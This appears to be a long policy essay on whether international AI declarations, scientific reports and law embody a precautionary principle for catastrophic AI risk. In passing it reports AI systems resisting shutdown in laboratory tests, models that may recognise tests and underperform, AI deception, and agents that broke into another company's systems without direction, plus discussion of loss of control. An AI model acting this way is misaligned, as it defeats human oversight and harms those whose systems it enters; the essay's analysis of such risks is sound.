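The turn may not be permanent. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" as one of the summit's two priorities. Some of the older wording has already returned in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a joint statement of 10 November 2026. At Bletchley, governments had called many of the risks "inherently international". The signatories of the 2026 statement describe the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently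 global" and write that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

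## The scientific reports written for governments

Governments kept commissioning scientific reports on AI risk while diplomats were taking the word "risk" out of the summit declarations. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit, where governments asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the research on advanced AI. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, which Bengio now co-chairs. Governments receive these reports but do not negotiate them, so the reports show how experts write about uncertain harm when delegations cannot edit the text.

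### Three editions of the safety report

Bengio's team published an interim edition in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. A shorter "Key Update" in October 2025 presented new evidence on how hard AI systems are to monitor and control. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit.

About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated experts to advise on the first full edition. Outside reviewers have included staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and at non-profit groups concerned with severe risk, such as SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The writers kept the final say over the content.

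The reports make no policy recommendations, which matters most where experts disagree. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable enough to cause loss of control, but three opinions about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. The third opinion is precautionary because it lets severity make up for doubtful likelihood, and the report lists it as one view among three.

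That edition appeared on 29 January 2025, and the safety paragraph of the Paris declaration had its final wording by the next day. Governments' nominees had already commented on drafts of the report before it was published. Yet the Paris text includes nothing from the report's discussion of loss of control.

### How the evidence dilemma arises

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report used the term "evidence dilemma" for the position that fast-moving technology puts governments in. It said further progress in AI could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. Researchers can usually study a capability only once some system has it. They then need months to design tests, run them and publish the results, and by that time developers may have released a more capable system.

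AI research can be well out of date by the time it is published. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if a research project takes 18 months from first test to publication, the newest systems will by then handle tasks roughly 6 to 23 times as long as the systems it tested could.

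According to the 2025 edition, measures a government takes early, on limited evidence, "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence could "leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities advance suddenly.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent an accident costing $100 billion. Researchers estimate a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, and a study will show whether it is in a year. Acting now costs $1 billion either way. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real, $1 billion if the study confirms the danger in time, and $100 billion if the accident happens first.

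If a real danger has a 10 percent chance of striking before the study is finished, waiting has an expected cost of about $0.55 billion and is the better choice. If that chance is 50 percent, the expected cost of waiting is about $2.5 billion and the government should act now. The danger is equally likely to be real in both cases, so the choice depends on how likely the harm is to arrive before the evidence. The two policies break even when that chance is about 20 percent.

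Nobody can estimate either probability for advanced AI with any confidence. The calculation therefore shows what a minister would need to know but doesn't determine what the minister should do.

The evidence dilemma differs from the precautionary principle in the same way. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration rules out one excuse for delay, whereas the dilemma rules out none and presents a drawback to each choice. Ministers can therefore quote its first half to support waiting or its second half to support early rules. On the four-part test, the dilemma includes a threat and an open admission of uncertainty, but no action or duty.

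The dilemma is still not quite neutral in practice, because officials often treat waiting as risk-free, and anyone who accepts the dilemma has to give up that assumption. The 2025 report also mentioned two ways to ease it. Companies and governments can agree in advance on measures that new evidence will trigger, as with the thresholds discussed at Seoul, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The second would reverse the burden of proof, although the report only described it as something some frameworks do.

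### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that regulation should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and of what reduces them, and that researchers did not yet have enough of either. They did not oppose regulation, but they wanted more research, more openness from developers, and a plan for how to respond to particular findings, such as a demonstrated capability. With such a plan, a government can decide early what it will do and act only when the evidence supports it.

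In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the published probabilities of human extinction from AI are guesses. A forecaster can derive a probability from the record of similar events, as insurers do with accidents; from a theory of how the event would come about, as astronomers do with asteroids; or from personal judgment. For extinction caused by AI, there is neither a record nor a tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts what people may do owes them better reasons than guesses.

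This argument is strong against anyone who bases policy on an estimated probability of extinction, but weaker against a precautionary principle, which is meant for cases where nobody can estimate the probability reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that without probabilities, any frightening story would justify any restriction. UNESCO's experts on precaution tried to prevent this in 2005 by requiring the harm to be scientifically plausible, but people who disagree about AI also disagree about what is plausible.

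*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that evidence is irreplaceable but warns that too high a standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect certain risks. Its historical examples are tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped delay regulation and protect both industries.

Any standard of proof determines what happens when proof is missing, even if everyone acts in good faith. If a company may release a model until somebody shows that it is dangerous, the company's preferred policy stays in force while research continues. If the company must first show that the model is safe, the same lack of evidence keeps the model off the market. A government that asks only for "more evidence" has usually chosen the first rule without saying so.

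In September 2024, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and to be able to shut their models down. He gave missing evidence as one reason, refusing to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. The state did not pass a narrower bill, Senate Bill 53, until a year later.

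A demand for proof is harder to meet when the companies that benefit from its absence hold much of the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It added that some models may recognise when they are being tested and could perform below their ability.

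None of this shows that a given restriction does more good than harm. A licensing rule based on a mistaken view of the danger could keep small firms out of the market for years, and officials seldom repeal such rules quickly.

The two sides agree on many measures, such as disclosure, incident reporting and outside testing. These impose a fairly small burden if the danger is imaginary and produce evidence sooner if it is real. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* lists 15 regulatory goals of this kind, and Bommasani and colleagues asked for several of the same things. The two sides still disagree about measures that delay or forbid a model, which are also the measures a precautionary principle would most obviously require.

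### The UN panel's mandate and members

General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025, created both the UN panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and presents an annual report to the dialogue. It may also issue shorter "thematic briefs". Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

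The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. The members read this as excluding chemical and biological misuse in the military domain, which puts state weapons programmes outside their remit. The examples of severe risk that ministers gave in Seoul did not include such programmes either.

Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that the UN considered more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The criteria were expertise, gender balance, a spread of disciplines and representation of all five UN regional groups. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

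Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, is a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Other members work on language technology, robotics, medicine or children's lives online. The panel's expertise therefore extends far beyond AI risk research, and its first report covers seven domains, including agriculture, jobs and culture.

The members first met in March 2026 and finished the report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said they had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That requirement is in tension with precaution, which is meant for questions that experts still dispute. But it also makes the warnings in the report harder to dismiss as one faction's view.

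### Catastrophic harm in the July 2026 report

The word "catastrophic" occurs twice in the body of the panel's July report. In the executive summary, the panel wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not define the phrase. Its first example is novices using AI maliciously, in a list that includes biotechnology, fraud and financial manipulation. Fraud can ruin people without being a catastrophe in the usual sense of harm on an extreme scale, so the examples make the word's meaning less clear.

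The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals on their own, would follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, AI systems had already violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These findings describe a missing safeguard without estimating how likely a disaster is.

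The second use of the word comes at the end of a section on agents. The panel wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting "need to" take account of who controls an agent, so that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Read literally, this is one of the most precautionary passages in any official text on AI, because the potential for catastrophic harm is enough reason not to build a system.

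The wording makes the passage less drastic, because "need to" applies to the legal frameworks, and not building dangerous systems is the purpose those frameworks should serve. Even so, the passage sets out what governments' rules must achieve, and the same section states that agentic AI "demands action". Both statements come close to prescribing policy, although the panel had a non-prescriptive mandate.

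Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents. But the panel listed the size of the danger, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic, among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

Many newspaper readers will have seen a stronger version. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story, opened by warning that there was no guarantee AI would not cause catastrophic harm. That sentence comes from a statement by Bengio, but Shein presented it as the assessment's own conclusion. Bengio's wording is close in meaning to the report's, though only the report's wording had to satisfy 40 people.

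### The evidence dilemma in the UN report

The evidence dilemma appears again in the same report, where the panel's chapter on governance cites the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* for it. The panel cites that edition at half a dozen other points. This citation is better evidence of where the idea came from than shared vocabulary usually provides, because the panel named its source. The two groups also share a leader, since Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel.

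The wording changed on the way, and the costs of acting early changed most.

| Text | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report, January 2025 | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society unprepared; mitigation perhaps impossible |
| Safety report, February 2026 | Ineffective measures may become entrenched | Society left open to serious harm |
| UN panel, executive summary, July 2026 | None given | Too late to decide |
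| UN panel, governance chapter, July 2026 | Decisions lack scientific grounding | Too late to intervene |

According to the panel's executive summary, policymakers need evidence to decide well, but it "might be too late" to decide once that evidence arrives. This version of the dilemma includes the risk of waiting but omits the risk of acting too early. A reader who stops at the summary would conclude that governments must act before the evidence is in, which is much closer to precaution than the 2025 wording. The governance chapter partly restores the omitted risk. The omission may only reflect the need to keep the summary short, but most ministers are more likely to read the summary than the chapter.

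The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and its answer was better measurement through harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and tracking of what systems do after release. These would all produce evidence sooner, but they don't address what a government should do if the evidence is still late.

The panel came closest to giving advice on that point in a boxed passage headed "Acting under uncertainty", where it wrote that governing under uncertainty is normal but that AI is unusual, partly because "mistakes are not always reversible". It observed that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that how to apply them is an open question. It did not propose a precautionary rule, which an environmental lawyer would expect here.

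### The Geneva dialogue

The panel published its report on 1 July 2026, and governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue. The United Nations designed the two to work together, so that governments would have independent evidence when they discussed AI and every member state would receive that evidence at the same time.

The meeting resulted in a summary by its co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia. A chairs' summary normally has less standing than a declaration, because the chairs write it on their own responsibility and governments do not adopt it line by line. A warning of catastrophic harm would not commit a state to anything in either the panel's report or a chairs' summary. In the report, it means that a broad majority of 40 experts could accept the warning, while in a chairs' summary it would mean that somebody at the meeting had raised it.

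Interviews published by UN News (2026) that month covered a range of dangers. Ressa spoke of an "information Armageddon" in which people can no longer tell fact from fiction, and Bengio of growing evidence that AI systems deceive. The interviews also raised the fear that AI in the wrong hands could be used for coercion and propaganda. Disinformation and coercion are familiar harms, and measures against them are largely preventive, but Bengio's concern calls for precaution.

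The panel had held back from telling governments what to do, but the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, did so at the launch. "My message to governments is simple: Do not wait," he told reporters, according to The National. His argument was more about power than uncertain harm. He said that governments and the public lose influence over AI's direction for as long as common rules are missing. In a separate statement quoted by The Straits Times, he added that "the cost of waiting is rising". The risk of waiting is one half of the evidence dilemma, and Guterres was free to draw a conclusion from it.

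The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform the second dialogue, which governments will hold in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

### The September brief on loss of control

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into systems at Hugging Face without anyone directing the individual steps. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, too late for the panel's report, whose evidence of AI systems disobeying safety instructions came from laboratories. When the panel warned that evidence emerges slowly, stronger evidence already existed that it had not seen.

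The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the incident in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dated 21 September. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. Its web page describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of one possible route to loss of control.

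The brief distinguishes two kinds of failure. An ordinary system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent usually helps. A misaligned system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, and greater competence can make it pursue that goal more effectively. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage at length. If the brief is right, waiting to address misalignment is risky, because the progress that reduces ordinary errors can make misalignment worse.

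The panel separated what had happened from what might follow. The breach is a known harm, so companies that close the gaps that allowed it are practicing prevention. Severe loss of control over more capable agents has not happened, and the brief gives no estimate of its probability or timing, so measures against it would be precaution.

According to the press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's brief does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty "as evidence that these systems will stay controllable". This is a rule about reasoning, like the "argumentative" versions of the precautionary principle that Sandin and colleagues described. It does not go as far as Principle 15, because it bars readers from mistaking uncertainty for safety but leaves governments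 free to delay action.

A news report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026; roughly, "UN: no need to wait until the risks are fully understood, countries should control AI agents in advance"), went further. According to the article, the panel held that loss of control is exactly the kind of problem the precautionary principle addresses, because the damage could be catastrophic and irreversible while science cannot yet establish its probability. Neither the panel's web page for the brief nor its press release mentions the principle, so the claim depends on one outlet's translation and should be treated with caution.

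If IT之家 rendered the passage accurately, the panel classified the danger as one the precautionary principle covers, which is less than the headline suggests. A government that rejects the principle, or accepts only a weak form of it, could agree and still do nothing. The "should" in the headline is a recommendation, but the panel says its role is to offer options, not recommendations. Those options come from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, where companies and regulators already use methods such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards.

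In 2026, Global Issues carried a UN News story under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, which similarly attributed a call for action to the whole panel. The clearest such call in the panel's own publicity came from one member, Qinghua Lu, who said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Members can urge action when they speak for themselves, and journalists tend to attribute their words to the whole panel.

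## How precautionary the texts are when compared

No text that governments agreed, from the OECD Principles to the New Delhi Declaration, combines a grave threat, an admission of uncertainty and a firm duty to act, though several contain two of the three. The table below applies the four-part test to each text and adds a column on irreversible harm, because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration covers damage that is "serious or irreversible". Companies and scientists, not governments, are responsible for the texts in the last three rows.

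| Text | Threat | Uncertainty | Action | Duty | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No excuse for delay | Cost-effective measures | "Shall" | One of two triggers |
| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | Unreasonable risk, undue harm | Future uses "may be hard to foresee" | Manage risk; be able to override systems | "Should" | Absent |
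| UNESCO, 2021 | Any harm; environmental harm in paragraph 86 | Harm need only be possible | Assess and preclude harm | "Should"; "must" in paragraph 86 | A human takes the decision |
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Capabilities "not fully understood" | Understand, and "as appropriate act" | "Resolve" | Absent |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | None specified | Evidence still needed | Joint research | "Support", "affirm" | Absent |
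| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Severe risk, with two examples | More data needed | Safeguards; proposals for thresholds | "Recognize", "plan" | Absent |
| Paris, 2025 | Risks to information integrity | Not linked to grave harm | Keep addressing those risks | A promise | Absent |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Understanding "remains important" | Voluntary tools | "Recognize", "take note" | Absent |
| Seoul companies, 2024 | Severe risk above a company's own threshold | "Evolving state of the science" | Mitigate or halt | "Commit" | Absent |
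| Safety report, 2025 | Loss of control, among others | Experts divided | None recommended | None | Mitigation may become impossible |
| UN panel, July 2026 | "Catastrophic harm" | Many questions open | Rules that keep dangerous systems from deployment | "Need to" | Mistakes "not always reversible" |

In the government texts, the duty to take precautions tends to be weaker where the threatened harm is worse. The one "must" attached to precaution concerns the environment, and the OECD's "should" concerns ordinary product safety. In passages on catastrophic or severe harm, governments say what they resolve, recognise or plan.

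Genre explains part of this. A recommendation sets out what somebody should do, so it needs "should" in almost every paragraph, while a summit communiqué records what leaders think. But the same contrast appears within *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, where genre can't explain it. Governments affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing" everyday problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. For the frontier risks that might end in catastrophe, they called it especially urgent to deepen understanding of the risks and of possible actions.

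The Ministerial Statement from Seoul, as reproduced by the Australian Department of Industry, probably contains the strongest phrase about risk in any of the summit texts. Ministers called it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", including risks from models not yet designed. The phrase is precautionary in spirit, but it covers everything from a leaked password to a bioweapon and doesn't identify who must act, so it is hard to see what would count as a breach.

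Most of the texts admit some ignorance, but governments at Bletchley and in Seoul treated it mainly as a reason for more research, whereas the Rio Declaration rules it out as an excuse for delaying action.

Irreversibility is the most surprising gap, because it gives the best reason for acting early. A government that waits too long over a reversible harm can still correct the mistake. A company can, for example, withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies. Of the government texts, only UNESCO's gives irreversible effects any role, in the rule on human decisions and in a paragraph requiring a meaningful explanation where the effect on a user is not "easily reversible". Both reports in the table, which scientists wrote for governments, do raise the point.

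### Bletchley's sentence on the Rio model

The Bletchley Declaration mentions catastrophe in only one sentence, which is a statement of fact. It records a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Recast in the form of Principle 15, with the additions that do the work in bold, it would read:

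> Where the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models threaten serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional, governments shall not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent it.

The first half barely changes. "Where" and "threaten" turn an observation into a condition, and the threat is already at least as grave as Rio requires. The text in bold adds someone who has the duty, a prohibition, a link between uncertainty and delay, and a reference to measures. Two sentences earlier, the declaration says that frontier capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", but it doesn't connect that uncertainty to the threat described here.

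Suppose an official in one of the signatory states proposes that developers test their most capable models for help with making pathogens before release. Two studies have found that such models help novices, and two have found no effect. The finance ministry replies that the government should wait for better studies. That reply is acceptable under the sentence governments agreed to, and arguably faithful to it, since they had called understanding urgent.

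Under the rewritten sentence, the ministry would need a different objection. It could still argue that the tests wouldn't work or would cost too much for the protection they give. It could also argue that the evidence is too weak to show a threat, since the rewrite, like Principle 15, doesn't say how much evidence is needed.

So the signatories would have given up one argument for delay without agreeing to a pause, a ban, a threshold or even the tests, and the declaration would still have had no legal force. The new sentence would not have conflicted with the Bletchley Declaration's support for "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, since a cost-effective measure is usually proportionate. The UN climate convention of 1992, which is a treaty, already had a similar formula.

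Two further changes would have strengthened the sentence, but also made it a much larger concession. Adding "or irreversible" after "catastrophic" would have covered modest but permanent harms. Replacing the prohibition with the duty in the definition by UNESCO's ethics commission, under which actions "shall be taken" against plausible but uncertain harm, would have required governments to act and set the minimum level of evidence that the sentence lacks.

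### Whether the law already requires precaution

If international law already obliges states to take precautions against catastrophic AI risk, it matters less that the declarations leave the duty out. Druzin and colleagues argue that it does. Their case has four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It extends beyond the environment to grave threats to human life, including extinction caused by AI.
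3. It requires states to act and does not merely allow them to.
4. The right to life separately obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including threats created by private companies.

There is good evidence for the principle's legal status within environmental law. Treaties on climate change, air pollution, fisheries and biodiversity recognise precaution. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) noted "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law", the unwritten law that binds states generally. In a 2024 advisory opinion, the full tribunal wrote that states "must apply the precautionary approach" when they regulate marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

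The main contrary authority is a 2006 World Trade Organization (WTO) panel in a dispute over European approvals of genetically modified products. The panel found that the legal debate was "still ongoing" and that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The panel left the question open rather than rejecting the principle.

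The finding is now twenty years old. Later rulings show a trend towards recognising precaution as customary law, but they have not established it as such. The 2024 opinion interpreted states' duties under the law of the sea, and the International Court of Justice, in its own climate opinion of July 2025, treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules. A lawyer could now say with some confidence that precaution is part of international environmental law, but whether it is a general principle of all international law is still disputed.

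Extending the precautionary principle to AI is harder. Druzin and colleagues point out that states accepted precaution to protect human health in agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They add that environmental law was centred on people from the start, and Principle 1 of the United Nations' Rio Declaration does place human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development". But Principle 15, on precaution, opens with "In order to protect the environment". The WTO's Appellate Body found in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation", and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law it was restricted to the environment.

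The analogy is reasonable as an argument about what the law should become, but as a description of the law it leaves out a difference between AI and most of the cases cited. Druzin and colleagues sort risks into those that scientists agree exist, those they accept as possible but can't put a likelihood on, and those whose existence they dispute. They place extinction by AI in the last group. Most of the court cases they cite concern mines, dumps, reservoirs and medicines, where people argued about how dangerous something was and seldom about whether it could be dangerous at all.

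Another difficulty is how much evidence precaution requires. The article describes the risk of extinction as generally agreed to be "non-zero", but almost anything carries a non-zero risk. In 2011 the ITLOS chamber asked for "plausible indications of potential risks", which is more than a bare possibility. Laboratory findings that models resist shutdown, or the breach at Hugging Face in 2026, are much better candidates for such indications. The article also reports surveys in which researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If those figures were reliable, ordinary risk management would justify strong measures without a precautionary principle.

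### Permission or obligation

Lawyers read precaution in at least three ways. The weakest reading permits a state to restrict something before the science is settled. A stronger one requires the state to take appropriate measures, and the strongest reverses the burden of proof.

Permission has the firmest support, and it could matter for AI. If a country barred a foreign model because a respected minority of scientists thought it dangerous, and the exporting country complained that the ban broke trade rules, the importing country could cite a 2001 WTO case about asbestos. The WTO's Appellate Body held in that case that a government setting health policy need not follow majority scientific opinion and may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". The importing country might still lose, because the same body had held in 1998 that precaution does not by itself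 override the text of a trade agreement.

The best precedent for an obligation to take precautions is the 2011 advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Its Seabed Disputes Chamber found that when a state sponsors companies to mine the deep seabed, the state's duty of care includes precaution. The parallel with AI is fairly close, because a government would be answerable for private firms doing technical work whose effects nobody fully understands. But states had agreed to a detailed regime for the seabed, and no such regime exists for AI.

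A weaker obligation is easier to defend. In a 2001 dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information about risks and devise ways to deal with them. If states have the same duty over AI, they have partly met it through joint testing and the international reports.

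Druzin and colleagues concede that a reversed burden of proof "has not yet received sufficient international support". The International Court of Justice declined to infer one from a precautionary approach in its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay. Druzin and colleagues still favour it for AI, arguing that developers hold most of the relevant information. That is a good reason for a legislature to adopt the rule, but it doesn't show that states have accepted it.

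### The right to life

Unlike a free-standing principle, human rights law has the advantage of existing courts and committees that hear complaints. It also applies indirectly to companies, which build most advanced AI. The treaties bind states, not firms, but a state must also protect people within its jurisdiction from private dangers, usually through licensing, supervision and penalties.

The main question is whether that duty covers uncertain dangers. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of "a real and immediate risk" to a particular person. The risk of extinction by AI would not meet that test. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on General Comment 36, a 2019 interpretation of the right to life by the UN Human Rights Committee, which covers "reasonably foreseeable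 threats" even if nobody dies. The Committee explicitly endorses a precautionary approach there, but in a passage on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development.

The cases that followed the article, or that it draws on, support its argument less than it suggests. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the committee considered islanders' fears that rising seas would make their homes uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. It found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. The European Court did find a breach in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), where a methane explosion at a rubbish tip had killed 39 people. But experts had warned the authorities of that danger two years earlier, so this was a failure of prevention rather than precaution. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) does invoke precaution, but it was decided under the right to private and family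 life.

Jurisdiction is also a problem, because China, one of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty containing the right to life. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right is also customary law and binds every country. That is widely accepted for the ban on arbitrary killing, but much less clear for a duty to regulate a technology that might one day be lethal.

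Even if all four steps held, states would still have wide discretion. The European Court gives governments room to choose their means (the "margin of appreciation"), and Druzin and colleagues deliberately don't specify what the regulation should contain. A country with a modest law on testing and supervision might already comply. The argument is therefore most useful against a government that does nothing.

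### The declarations as evidence of law

A practice becomes customary law when states generally follow it and accept that the law requires it. Declarations can be evidence of either the practice or the acceptance. Judges have come to rely on the Rio formula as such evidence, and in principle they could begin to use the AI declarations in the same way.

At present the texts are poor evidence for a duty of precaution, most plainly because they contain no such duty, so states that follow them to the letter are not practising it. Governments also took care to deny that they were accepting obligations. UNESCO's text and the New Delhi Declaration published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade both stress voluntary action. The OECD Council can adopt Decisions, which bind its members unless they abstain, but for AI it chose a Recommendation.

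The trend does not help the legal argument either. Custom grows when states repeat a rule, and references to catastrophic and severe harm became rarer in the main summit declarations after 2024. When governments discussed potential catastrophe at Bletchley without mentioning the precautionary principle, they gave a court little reason to think they felt bound by it. This does not show that they rejected the principle, and a defender of the legal argument can fairly reply that states don't need to restate it for AI if it already covers every grave threat.

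Binding instruments are better evidence of precaution. Under Article 16 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. No summit text goes that far. But the duty is only to assess, and it depends on the state's own judgment that a use is incompatible with these principles, not on uncertainty about a grave harm.

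The Bletchley Declaration may matter more in court as evidence of knowledge. In the human rights cases, courts consider what a state knew or could reasonably have foreseen. A government that endorsed the declaration's warning of potential catastrophic harm in 2023 would find it harder to argue, after a disaster, that nobody could have foreseen it. The scientific reports, which governments commissioned and received, would weaken that argument further. Neither the declaration nor the reports create a duty, but both could help show that a state had breached an existing one.

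### The charge of paralysis

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known philosophical objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Taken strictly, a strong precautionary principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, but both regulating and doing nothing can cause such harm. Sunstein concluded that the principle threatens to be paralysing, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

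UNESCO's paragraph 25 calls for measures to preclude any possible harm, which could rule out every option. A hospital that installs a diagnostic system may harm patients whom the system misjudges, but refusing the system may harm patients whose tumours the doctors miss. If the hospital must preclude all possible harm, it can do neither. Applying proportionality would let the hospital choose, but only by weighing the harms, which a strict rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

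The objection does not apply to Principle 15 or the rewritten Bletchley sentence, because they forbid only the use of uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It does not apply to the companies' halt clause either, because that clause takes effect only above a threshold and so does not affect most of what a developer does.

As Druzin and colleagues stress, Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* accepts that precaution "has a legitimate place" where people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign probabilities to it. For those cases, Sunstein proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which calls for a large margin of safety achieved by the least costly means. Critics who cite the book against all precautionary regulation of AI therefore leave out part of its argument. The principle also has limits as an argument for regulation, because it still requires somebody to show that the catastrophe is a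 serious possibility and that a cheaper safeguard would not do.

### The cost to innovation

The most politically influential objection is that precaution would sacrifice AI's benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because he considers its benefits certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether the danger exists. He thinks regulators should wait until they know more. In a 2019 paper for a technology think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warned that applying the precautionary principle to AI would "limit innovation and discourage adoption", at the expense of growth and social progress.

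Delay does harm, which can include deaths. A new model that helps find a treatment a year sooner saves the people who would have died in that year. Writers who favour precaution sometimes treat delay as harmless.

Still, McGinnis compares the benefits of AI as a whole with the risk from the most advanced models. If a rule holds back one frontier model for three months, people lose only three months of whatever that model adds to those already available. The proposal to wait for more knowledge also depends on that knowledge arriving before the harm, and the risk that it won't is one half of the evidence dilemma.

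Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution requires measures to be cost-effective, not to pass a cost-benefit test. A measure is cost-effective if it is the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety. It passes a cost-benefit test only if that level of safety is worth the cost, and working that out requires probabilities that nobody has. Requiring only cost-effectiveness avoids this impossible calculation, but it doesn't by itself limit spending, because the cheapest way to reach a very high level of safety may still be ruinously expensive.

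The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle, published in 2006, roughly marks the upper end of the comparison. It builds on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under these conditions, maximin is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and could hardly accept the possible outcomes of the risky options. Gardiner added that only realistic outcomes count.

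The invented numbers below show how this works for a government deciding about a new model. In this example, testing always detects a dangerous model, and the government then blocks it.

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −1,000 |
| Release only after testing | 9 | 0 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the model at once has by far the worst possible outcome. Testing avoids that outcome and loses at most one point. Gardiner's conditions therefore support testing but not a permanent ban, which gives no more protection than testing and loses nine points. The innovation objection is weak in a case like this.

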